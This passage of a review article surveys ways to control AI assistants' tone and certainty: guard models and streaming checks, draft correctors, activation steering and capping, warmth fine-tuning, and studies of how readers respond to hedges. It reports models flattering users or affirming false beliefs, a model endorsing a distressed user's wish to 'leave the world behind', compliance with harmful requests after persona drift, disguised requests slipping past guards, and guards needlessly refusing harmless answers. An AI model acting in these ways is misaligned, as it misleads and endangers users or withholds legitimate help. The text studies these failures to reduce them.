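Some guards also judge an answer by the request that came before it. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. Switching to the unsafe request raised the share of answers labelled unsafe by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. Two guards that use separate instructions for judging requests and answers showed almost no increase.

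This matters for tone because the strongest cue is often in the user's message. The warfarin question contains "I'm sure it's fine" whether the draft agrees with the user or politely corrects them. A gate with this weakness could block a good correction because the question seemed to invite flattery.

### Checking a draft as it appears

A streaming guard checks each piece of text as the primary model produces it, so the product can still show the answer word by word. The guard must therefore evaluate sentences before they are complete.

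Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, describe an answer about preventing overdoses that a streaming guard may block at the word "overdose", before the rest of the sentence makes the purpose clear. A guard could also block too early at "You're right", which might begin the bad warfarin draft or a good one, such as "You're right that lots of people take ibuprofen for back pain, but it isn't safe with warfarin unless your doctor has agreed."

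FreoStream adds a second check that runs only after the streaming guard raises an alarm. The second check uses the same small model with an extra trained component. It predicts a summary of the rest of the answer, reasons about the text so far together with that prediction, and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

Wang and colleagues tested the system on answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to four sets of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. GPT-5 judged whether each result was a needless refusal.

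| Check (all use models of 0.6 billion parameters) | What it reads | Needless refusals, GPT-4o | Needless refusals, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | The complete answer | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | The complete answer | 10.6% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | The answer so far | 28.4% | 19.4% |
| FreoStream | The answer so far and a predicted continuation | 7.2% | 9.4% |

The prediction step accounts for nearly all of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues removed it and kept their other changes, the false-alarm rates rose back to 28.7% and 20.9%. This second check cancelled roughly three-quarters of the false alarms on GPT-4o's answers and a little over half of those on DeepSeek-R1's.

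Requiring two verdicts could also let more harmful text through, because the second check can cancel a correct alarm but cannot raise a new one. In tests with disguised harmful requests to GPT-4o, 12.5% succeeded with the second check and 12.0% without it. This small increase is worth accepting for so many fewer false alarms. On the hardest collection of harmless requests, though, DeepSeek-R1's users would still have received refusals 24% of the time.

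The second check runs while the primary model keeps writing, which keeps the delay short. But the check may take some time, and unless the product holds back the text until it finishes, the user can read the suspicious passage before it is blocked. A user who has read "that's completely fine" may not wait for the correction.

A more basic reason that streaming suits harmful content better than tone is that a dangerous instruction usually occupies an identifiable passage, whereas an answer can become sycophantic through many small concessions or an omission. A streaming guard could catch "completely fine" as it appears, but it can't detect that the answer omits the risk of bleeding until the answer is complete. FreoStream's predicted continuation might help, but Wang and colleagues tested it only on safety and list prediction quality as a limitation.

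### Irrelevant text can change the verdict

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found that adding retrieved documents, which may supply facts a guard lacks, can also make the guard less reliable. Five guards judged about 54,000 answers from eight models, once with only the user's question and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages added to it. Although the passages gave the guards no reason to change their verdicts, an average of 8.4% of verdicts changed, with rates for individual guards from about 5% to 15%.

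She and colleagues checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong. If that sample is representative, adding the passages turns about five in every 100 verdicts from right to wrong and corrects three.

A search engine had chosen those passages for their relevance to the question. When She and colleagues used random passages instead, four of the five guards changed their verdicts slightly less often. The number of passages also made little difference, since a single passage caused most of the instability.

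Simple remedies helped only a little. Instructing the guards to ignore the retrieved documents reduced the number of changed verdicts for all five guards. Having the largest guard reason for longer reduced its rate of changed verdicts by about 1.5 percentage points.

A gate that checks facts can't ignore the documents. A page about warfarin interactions would be the best evidence against the bad draft, so the gate has to use that page without letting a neighbouring page about back pain affect its verdict. A developer could test this by adding irrelevant pages to cases with known answers and counting how many verdicts change.

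### Repairing a draft

A corrector tries to turn a bad draft into a usable answer instead of blocking it. For Aligner, an early example published in 2024, a team at Peking University trained a small model on questions, each with an original answer and an improved one. The team first trained the model to copy answers, so that it would start from the original text and learn what to change. Because Aligner works only on finished text, a developer can attach it to a much larger primary model without retraining that model.

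LLaDA-Guard can also repair unsafe text, although it wasn't trained specifically to do so. It hides each word in turn and measures how far the unsafe score falls. It then removes the words that lower the score most when hidden, since they are the most likely source of the problem, and fills the gaps with words that fit the label "safe". It repeats this process until a separate guard accepts the text or it reaches a limit on the number of changes.

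Lek and colleagues tested this on users' requests, not on assistants' answers. With the largest allowance for changes, the separate guard accepted 99% of the rewritten requests in one collection, 55% in another and 17% in a third. The paper reports an average of 60.7%, but those three figures average 57%.

Passing another guard is weak evidence that a repair is good. In one example, the system turned a request for "the best ways to cause the end of the world" into one for the best ways to "understand the concept of the universe". The new text is safe, but it is a different request. The same method might replace "completely fine" with "quite common" in the warfarin draft, which would remove the phrase that raised the score but still leave out the fact the user needs.

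A system might be safer if it repaired only small faults. *Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about academic policy at the University of South Carolina. It must not recommend courses or speculate about how the university will decide a case. One component refuses prohibited questions before the system looks anything up. Another checks the draft answer, automatically corrects minor violations and rejects drafts with major ones.

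The rule makes sense, since removing one speculative sentence from an otherwise sound answer is less disruptive than refusing to answer. But Torkian and Zhou don't define a minor violation, and elsewhere they say the same component replaces any draft that breaks the rules with a standard refusal. They also don't test the quality of the corrected answers.

In a test of its refusals, the system correctly refused 12 of 14 unsafe questions and answered 14 of 15 harmless ones. With so few cases, the true rate of correct refusals could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 98%. The totals combine the check on questions with the check on drafts, so they don't show how well the draft check works on its own.

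The test of the system's citation rule, which requires every substantive answer to cite at least one policy document, is more relevant to certainty. Reviewers found unsupported claims in two of 20 answers without the rule and in none of 20 with it, while refusals rose from 5.0% to 6.7% of questions. Requiring three citations raised refusals to 10.0% with no further reduction in unsupported claims. Chance could easily explain a difference of two answers, as Torkian and Zhou acknowledge. Still, a missing citation is much easier to detect than an unjustified tone of certainty, and the rule provides a clear basis for withholding a claim.

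### How long the checks take

The time a check takes depends heavily on the model and the hardware. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) ran Llama Guard 3 on seven texts using a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. The first check took 12.8 seconds because the model had to load, and the other six took 0.8 to 1.4 seconds each. Seven texts are too few to establish a typical delay, and the paper reports other times ranging from 0.2 to 1.8 seconds.

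Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, report a median latency of 95 milliseconds for a guard that runs on Uber's own infrastructure. They rejected commercial models from outside providers because sending each message to another company's servers took too long. They also tried a smaller guard, which had a median latency of 81 milliseconds but wrongly blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests. The guard they chose wrongly blocked at most 1% in the same tests.

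On the test of hostile requests, a slower guard, at 150 milliseconds, wrongly approved 7%, compared with 15% for the guard Uber chose. Uber accepted the extra misses in exchange for speed and slightly fewer false alarms. A developer whose users ask about medicines might reasonably choose the slower guard.

These figures understate the wait that a full-draft gate causes. Suppose the primary model takes eight seconds to write an answer and normally shows the first words after one second. A gate that needs the complete answer delays those words until the answer is finished, so the user waits seven seconds longer even if the check is instant. If the gate rejects the draft and the model has to write another, the wait roughly doubles. A streaming guard avoids most of this delay, but it checks the answer before it is complete. That trade-off may be justified for catching an obviously dangerous passage,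 but it is harder to justify for judging the balance of the whole answer.

### From harmful content to tone

Uber's guard checks whether each message falls within a particular assistant's job, which is less clear-cut than whether the message is harmful. For a banking assistant, a harmless request for a poem may be unacceptable. Pal and colleagues tested the guard on 2,180 mostly synthetic messages, including users' requests and assistants' replies.

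With only a general description of the assistant, the guard caught 93% of hostile messages but only 57% of harmless messages outside the assistant's job. Pal and colleagues then gave the guard a written list of the assistant's tasks and revised the list after studying the guard's mistakes. The guard then caught 94% of out-of-scope messages, while the share of legitimate messages it wrongly blocked stayed at about 3.7%.

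On its own, a list of forbidden behaviour caught only 15% of the out-of-scope messages, because nobody can list every topic that a banking assistant should avoid. Adding it to the list of permitted behaviour raised the false alarm rate from 3.6% to 8.2%. For tone, this suggests that developers should describe what a good answer does, such as correcting a dangerous belief near the beginning, instead of listing phrases to ban.

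The high scores partly reflect how Uber built the test. The researchers based the correct labels on the same list of permitted behaviour that the guard used, so the test measures only how well the guard applied the list. It doesn't measure whether the list was right, and writing the right list may be the hardest part of controlling tone.

Research on sycophancy has the same difficulty, because researchers disagree about what counts as sycophantic. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) points out that earlier work mostly measured how sycophantic a model was across many questions. A gate, however, has to classify a single new answer. The paper treats this as a yes-or-no decision for a detector with no access to the model's internals, and sets up a benchmark with 17 models from five families. It defines sycophancy narrowly, because earlier measurements had been criticised for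 mixing different behaviours.

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a language model labels each answer as sycophancy, rejection of the user's premise, or neither. Any answer that agrees with the premise counts as sycophancy. This rule can work in a test where every premise is wrong, but in a product it would flag an assistant that correctly agreed that ibuprofen and paracetamol are safe to take together.

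*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 instead. A score of 2 means a slight bias towards agreement, and a score of 3 means a clear pattern of agreement without critical engagement. This scale is closer to how people think about tone, but a gate still needs a score at which it blocks. A gate that blocked every answer scoring 3 or higher would withhold some good ones, because an answer that simply confirms a correct belief also shows agreement without critical engagement.

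The same scale requires the judging model to quote up to seven consecutive words that justify its score. This works for "You're right, that's completely fine", but less well for an answer that flatters someone's business plan by leaving out its main weakness, because there are no words to quote. LLaDA-Guard's method of finding and replacing suspicious words would have the same problem.

Some earlier measurements avoid this problem by asking a model the same question with and without the user's opinion. A gate could do the same by removing "I'm sure it's fine" from the warfarin question and asking the primary model again. If the new answer warned about bleeding, that would be good evidence that the user's opinion had changed the first one. But the check would require a second full answer, and it would miss the mistake if the model wrongly called the combination safe even without the user's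 opinion.

Correcting one fault can also create another. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026), which tests a gate against sycophancy, counts four behaviours as sycophantic: agreeing with a false claim, calling a clear matter "nuanced", bringing up irrelevant exceptions that make a false claim seem partly right, and praising the user so warmly before a correction that they still feel vindicated. Under these criteria, a layer that hedged every medical answer to prevent overconfidence could make a clear warning about warfarin sycophantic. A gate against sycophancy would then block an answer that was acceptable before the layer changed it.

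## Experiments that control tone and certainty inside the model

Gates and correctors work on text that the primary model has already written, while a steering controller acts before the model picks the next word. It estimates how strongly a trait is present in the model's activations and then changes those activations.

### Adding a direction and limiting it

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, its state for a given word is a list of several thousand numbers, h. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of such lists, so moving h along that direction produces more of the trait. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the basic intervention is

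h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. A negative α weakens the trait.

To find v, researchers usually average the activations for answers that show the trait, do the same for answers that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. Suppose h had only two numbers, and flattering answers averaged (5, 2) while plain ones averaged (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives v = (1, 0), so the first number in h measures how flattering an answer is. This number is the projection of h onto v, written ⟨h, v⟩.

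A controller can add the same amount every time, or it can act only when the projection leaves a set range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use the second method, which they call activation capping. Their formula for keeping a projection at or above a minimum τ is

h′ = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose v stands for a measured, professional manner and τ is 5. If the projection is 2, the difference is 2 − 5 = −3. The minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, so subtracting −3v adds 3v. If the projection is 9, the difference is 9 − 5 = 4. The minimum of 4 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes.

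| Projection before | After always adding 3 | After enforcing a minimum of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 9 | 12 | 9 |

Both methods correct the first case. Constant addition also changes the other two, which needed no correction, and a large enough addition can make the text theatrical or incoherent. For an unwanted trait such as flattery, a developer would set a maximum instead by replacing min with max.

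### Steering expressed certainty

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that controls how doubtful its answers sound. They had models answer trivia questions and used another model to score the doubt in each answer. They then compared activations at the end of the questions that drew the most doubtful answers with activations at the end of those that drew the least. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the two groups of activations separated clearly from the middle layers onwards. Adding the direction made answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them more assertive.

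The controller built on this finding sets α separately for each question. It samples several answers and estimates the model's internal uncertainty from how widely they differ in meaning. It then sets α to this estimate minus the doubt the answers express, or to 0 if the result is negative. For example, if internal uncertainty is 0.8 and expressed doubt is 0.3, α is 0.5. Because α is never negative, the controller can add a missing hedge but can't remove a needless one.

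Ji and colleagues applied this to answers that a detector had flagged as probably wrong. The table shows averages before and after steering over three sets of trivia questions.

| Model | Confident wrong answers | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
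| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Confident errors fell by about 30% on average, but the models also lost one or two correct answers in every 100. Much of the improvement came from models declining to answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 points and wrong answers of any kind fell by 6.7, so refusals made up roughly two-thirds of the gain. The rest was wrong answers that now carried a hedge. For Qwen2.5, refusals made up a little over a third of the gain. Refusals are better than confident mistakes, but they don't express the finely graded certainty that the method aims for.

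In a control experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Ji and colleagues also pushed the activations of the flagged answers in random directions. On one question set, this reduced confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the real direction reduced them to 19.0%. On the other two sets, random pushes achieved about 36% and 40% of the real direction's effect. The direction clearly matters on those two sets, but some of the benefit comes from disturbing an answer that was already likely to be wrong.

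The direction transferred between question sets. A direction taken from the first set cut confident errors on the second from 40.2% to 26.2%, the same reduction as a direction taken from the second set itself. This is more encouraging than Liu and Cohan's finding that the meaning of a model's hedges shifts between datasets, but all three sets contain short factual questions. Long answers, where one sentence may need a hedge and the next may not, have not been tested.

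Sampling several answers to every question is slow, so Ji and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that predict both kinds of uncertainty from the activations at the end of the question. A product could run these before the model starts writing its answer. With the probes, confident errors on the first question set fell only from 23.3% to 22.3%, a quarter of the drop from sampling, though Ji and colleagues call the probes' results somewhat worse but comparable.

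This method also fails when the primary model repeats the same mistake. If the model called the warfarin combination safe every time, α would be 0 and "completely fine" would stay in the answer.

### Persona vectors and sycophancy

In 2025 Anthropic researchers applied the same idea to character traits, including sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated process generates answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and the persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets. Developers can use the vector to monitor a model, or subtract it while the model writes. In preventative steering, they apply it during further training so that the training data are less likely to instil the trait permanently.

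*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) audited these methods on Llama and Qwen models. Before steering, the models showed the unwanted traits in 4% to 34% of cases. Subtracting the vectors while the models wrote reduced this to below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89%, except when steering against Llama's tendency to invent facts, where it fell to 40% at one strength. The test of preventative steering was harder, because training on bad examples without it raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. Preventative steering kept coherence steady but only partly suppressed the traits.

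The audit also measured how models responded to harmful requests, since a vector for one trait may overlap with the model's tendency to refuse. Most of these side effects improved safety, but the one for sycophancy in Llama did not. That result could be noise, because each measurement came from a single run without confidence intervals. It still gives developers a reason to rerun safety tests after changing a trait that seems to affect only tone.

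Reducing sycophancy may not require a vector made for that purpose. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered Gemma and Qwen models with ready-made vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic and a judge, and compared these with a vector made from sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. The best critical roles reduced the models' preference for the sycophantic answer 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did on Gemma and 98% as much on Qwen. The sceptic and judge vectors introduced no errors on 16 facts, which is too few to rule out a loss of general ability.

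Developers should be a little worried that a sceptic's vector works so well, because a sceptic doubts people who are right as well as people who are wrong. Fein and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to remove sycophancy from reward models.

*FIGS* (2026) found a similar drawback in current assistants, using instructions instead of steering. It tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 scenarios that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved validation. An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in every model, but it also made the models fail more often to validate users who deserved it. About half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test with four assistants, an accuracy instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still increased such failures in two of them. Tests of steering against agreement should therefore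 include cases in which the user is right.

### Limiting drift from the usual assistant

In *FIGS*, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. A limit suits a trait that builds up over a conversation, because the controller can change ordinary replies little and act when the model has drifted.

Lu and colleagues looked for such drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and again as itself. They subtracted the average activation of the roles from that of the default assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. They simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when the user discussed emotional troubles or pressed them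 about their own consciousness.

Models that had moved away from the assistant end were more likely to comply with a harmful request in the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The correlations are only moderate because a model can move away from the assistant end without becoming harmful. For example, the angel and demon personas are about equally far from that end, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

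Lu and colleagues then applied activation capping to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But they had chosen the layers and limits by trying many combinations on these same tests and keeping the one that scored best, so the results on new material would probably be somewhat worse.

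Two replayed conversations are more relevant to deference. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen assured the user that they were "not losing touch with reality". With capping, Qwen responded to the same messages with appropriate doubt. In the other, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version responded to the messages as signs of serious distress. These are individual cases with simulated users, and Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies were the best possible.

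Capping also has drawbacks that the paper's tests would not detect. The limit lies close to the average projection of ordinary assistant answers, so it must slightly alter many answers that had nothing wrong with them. Requests for a specific authorial voice caused drift too, so capping could give a blander narrator to a novelist who wants a rougher, more ironic one. None of the four ability tests measures creative writing. If the default assistant already flatters people, holding the model close to that default will preserve the flattery.

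### Training models to be warmer

Steering experiments mostly test whether a trait can be changed. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether models stay accurate when their tone changes. They changed the tone through training, without steering or a separate layer. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer tone while preserving the content. They then trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the result.

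The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The increase depended on what else the user's message contained.

| The user's message | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of deference to the model | 5.2 |
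| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The average of 7.4 points is a better guide to the basic effect than the range of 10 to 30 points in the abstract. Warm models were also about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. The warfarin user fits that pattern because they already believe the combination is fine, and would fit it more closely if they also wrote that the pain was getting them down.

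To check whether any retraining would do the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals in general knowledge and mathematics, apart from an 8.6-point drop in general knowledge for Llama-8b.

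The rewriting instructions make the result harder to interpret. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the earlier version of the paper, includes them in full. They required GPT-4o to keep every factual detail, but also to reassure users and validate their feelings. Reassurance is partly a matter of tone, but telling a patient not to worry also implies that the danger is small. The models may have learned to reassure people in general, including people whose beliefs were false. If so, the experiment tested tone and deference together.

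### Warmth or forgetting

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion that warmth caused the damage. They rebuilt the training data as a larger set of 15,870 conversations and added a control that the earlier work lacked, in which they trained models on the original replies without changing the tone. This control should have done little harm if warmth were the cause, but averaged over three models of about 8 billion parameters each, it did as much harm as warm training.

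| Test | Change after training on the original replies | Change after training on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Shi and colleagues blame distribution shift, meaning that the casual conversations in the training data differ too much from the test questions. The small models lose some ability regardless of tone.

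Both teams could be right about the models they tested. The cold-tone control used much larger models, and the one small model in the earlier study was the only one to lose general knowledge. Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations, and their falsehood and medical tests were multiple-choice, which leaves less room for a warm answer to become falsely reassuring. The cold control is still good evidence that something in the warm style hurt the larger models' performance.

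A second experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some support to the original warning. They built a smaller training set that resembled the tests, which removed most of the general damage. Uniform warmth then barely affected the three factual tests in the table, but on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, honesty fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. A model can evidently keep its facts and still become less likely to state them. When the training data instead matched the tone to the task, such as a firm tone for mistaken opinions and a warm one for emotional support, honesty changed by −8, +20 and −6 points.

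Llama remained sycophantic even with the tone matched. On a forced-choice test, it resisted the user's view in 9.6% of answers, up from 3.7%.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report another side effect of warmth training: it makes models easier to manipulate into harmful answers. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no drop in refusals on their own test. Cheung and Yang also propose changing the training data to pair disagreeable users with warm, calming replies. Such examples show a model how to be kind to someone without giving in to them.

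### What this means for a separate layer

The clearest risk in these experiments comes from making the primary model warmer while it is still determining the content of its answer. Context notes carry some of the same risk. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave models the warmth instructions as a system prompt, the damage was smaller and less consistent than after training, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b when the user stated a false belief.

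The effect of a context note depends on both its wording and the model. In tests by Shi and colleagues, a prompt for constant warmth cut GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%, while one that reserved warmth for emotional content gave its best score. The constant-warmth prompt halved Llama's score on medical reasoning but raised its mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the long instructions helped it to reason. A developer who changes the primary model therefore can't assume that an old context note will still work.

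The evidence against an editor, which changes the tone after the primary model has written a reply, is weaker because neither team tested one in a product. GPT-4o did work much like an editor when it produced the warm training data, rewriting finished replies under instructions to keep the content. Ibrahim and colleagues inspected 50 of the rewrites before they went ahead, but they didn't measure how often a rewrite changed a fact or weakened a correction. An editor does leave two texts to compare, so a checker can confirm that "don't take ibuprofen with warfarin" is still there after the change of tone.

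The component that sets the tone has to detect the user's emotional state correctly. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. Honesty under pressure improved in all six models they tested this way, but medical reasoning got worse in five of them. The untrained Llama's medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering their medical question. That referral would be unnecessary for a patient who is just fed up with back pain.

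### Who can steer, and who can check

Steering requires access to a model's activations. A company that rents a commercial model over the internet usually sees only text, so it can use context notes, gates and editors but not persona vectors. For the same reason, the steering experiments used open models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues used models without reasoning training or with reasoning switched off, and they name frontier and reasoning models as the next to test.

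Each model also needs its own calibration. The same steering strength changed Qwen2.5's expressed doubt much less than Llama's or Mistral's, because Qwen2.5's activations are larger. *Playing Devil's Advocate* found that the strengths also need tuning for each task. A developer who updates the primary model would have to find the directions, layers and limits again, which removes some of the speed advantage of a separate component.

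Users can't inspect how steering changed an answer. A patient could read in an editor's log that "completely fine" was changed to "not safe", but a steering log would contain projections and strengths, and a patient couldn't interpret a projection of 4.2. An auditor could rerun the conversation with steering switched off to see what the model might otherwise have written. This requires generating a second answer, and random variation between runs can account for part of the difference between the two.

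A developer could also read the activations without changing them. Lu and colleagues suggest using the Assistant Axis as a live measure of drift. A router could then move a drifting conversation to another model, or a gate could hold the next draft for a closer check. A false alarm would take extra time but leave the activations unchanged, and the log would record an ordinary decision that a person can review.

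## Studies of how readers respond to confidence, hedges and tone

Steering can make a model sound less certain, and an editor can do the same to a finished draft. These changes help only if readers make better decisions as a result. Experiments with readers test whether they do, though the experiments don't all measure the same thing.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is what a reader believes or feels about an assistant, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the reader does, such as giving the assistant's answer as their own. Appropriate reliance means following the assistant's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. If a layer makes people equally suspicious of every answer, trust and reliance both fall, but people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

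The model from earlier gets 70 answers in 100 right. Suppose readers accept 90% of its answers without a hedge and 60% with one, and have no other way to tell right from wrong. These rates are invented, but they show how the four possible outcomes change together.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 63 | 7 | 27 | 3 | 66 |
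| A hedge on every answer | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 | 54 |
| A hedge on the 28 answers that failed repeated sampling | 60 | 10 | 22 | 8 | 68 |

When every answer is hedged, readers accept 9 fewer errors but reject 21 more right answers. Reporting only that readers accepted a third fewer errors would make the hedging layer look like a success. The layer could still be worthwhile if accepting an error does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. The harm of rejecting a right answer varies, since a reader who then rings a pharmacist loses a few minutes, while one who rejects a correct warning against taking ibuprofen with warfarin may take both.

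The selective hedge does better, but it improves the total by only two because the confidence signal behind it is mediocre. Researchers often score such signals by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The repeated sampling in this example scores 0.73, which is within the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives as typical for realistic factual questions. In one case from that paper, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would discard more than half of the model's right answers.

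### First-person and impersonal hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested hedges on 404 people in the United States, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three groups saw answers based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which were right for four of the eight questions. One saw no hedges, one saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like" on half the answers, and one saw impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear, but it seems like" on half.

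The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were as likely to be right as unhedged ones. All participants could look up information.

| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
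| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |

People who saw unhedged AI answers did about 10 points worse than people who had no AI. They used their own internet searches for only 19% of their answers, compared with 93% in the group without AI. This is fairly direct evidence that people follow faulty AI answers when they could have found better ones, although the AI was wrong half the time, which makes this a severe test.

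First-person hedges recovered most of the loss. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two kinds of hedge.

With random hedges, people agreed with the AI less often but were more accurate, which suggests that the answers they stopped following were mostly wrong. Within the first-person group, accuracy was about the same on hedged answers (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%), so a few hedges may have made people more careful with everything they read. General caution helps when half the answers are wrong, but with an assistant that is right 95 times in 100, it would mostly lead people to check correct answers.

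An impersonal hedge keeps an editor from misreporting the primary model's confidence. In the experiment, it also didn't make people less willing to use the system, but its benefit is less certain. Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* suggests first-person hedges to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and tells developers to test them with their own users.

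### What a model knows and what readers think it knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers can judge an answer from its wording. The researchers showed 301 people 40 exam or trivia questions each, with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

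On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones. Readers of the ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing, and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

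A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and the certainty they expressed (sure, somewhat sure or not sure). Readers were more confident when the wording was more certain. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An editor that adds a long paragraph to justify its hedge could therefore partly cancel the hedge's effect.

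Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a layer that matches wording to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings of explanations that already matched, such as those that said "not sure" when confidence was low. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated, and readers were better at identifying wrong answers. Nobody used such a system, but the result supports the basic idea of faithful calibration.

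However, the participants' answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Across the exam experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. Better wording helped them see when to doubt the model, but they didn't know enough to choose a better answer.

In the medical experiment, by contrast, people could search the internet. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results, and it somewhat supports the idea that a good hedge includes a next step for the reader.

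Steyvers and colleagues point out that the trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* didn't use real model outputs. The paper's finding that people rely on plain answers almost as much as emphatic ones may not hold for longer answers, where readers also have an explanation to judge.

### Confident wording and missed errors

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined whether tone affects how carefully people check an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 crowdworkers in the United States saw a picture and short description of one social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, while the rest left out a necessary step, contradicted itself or contained an invented detail.

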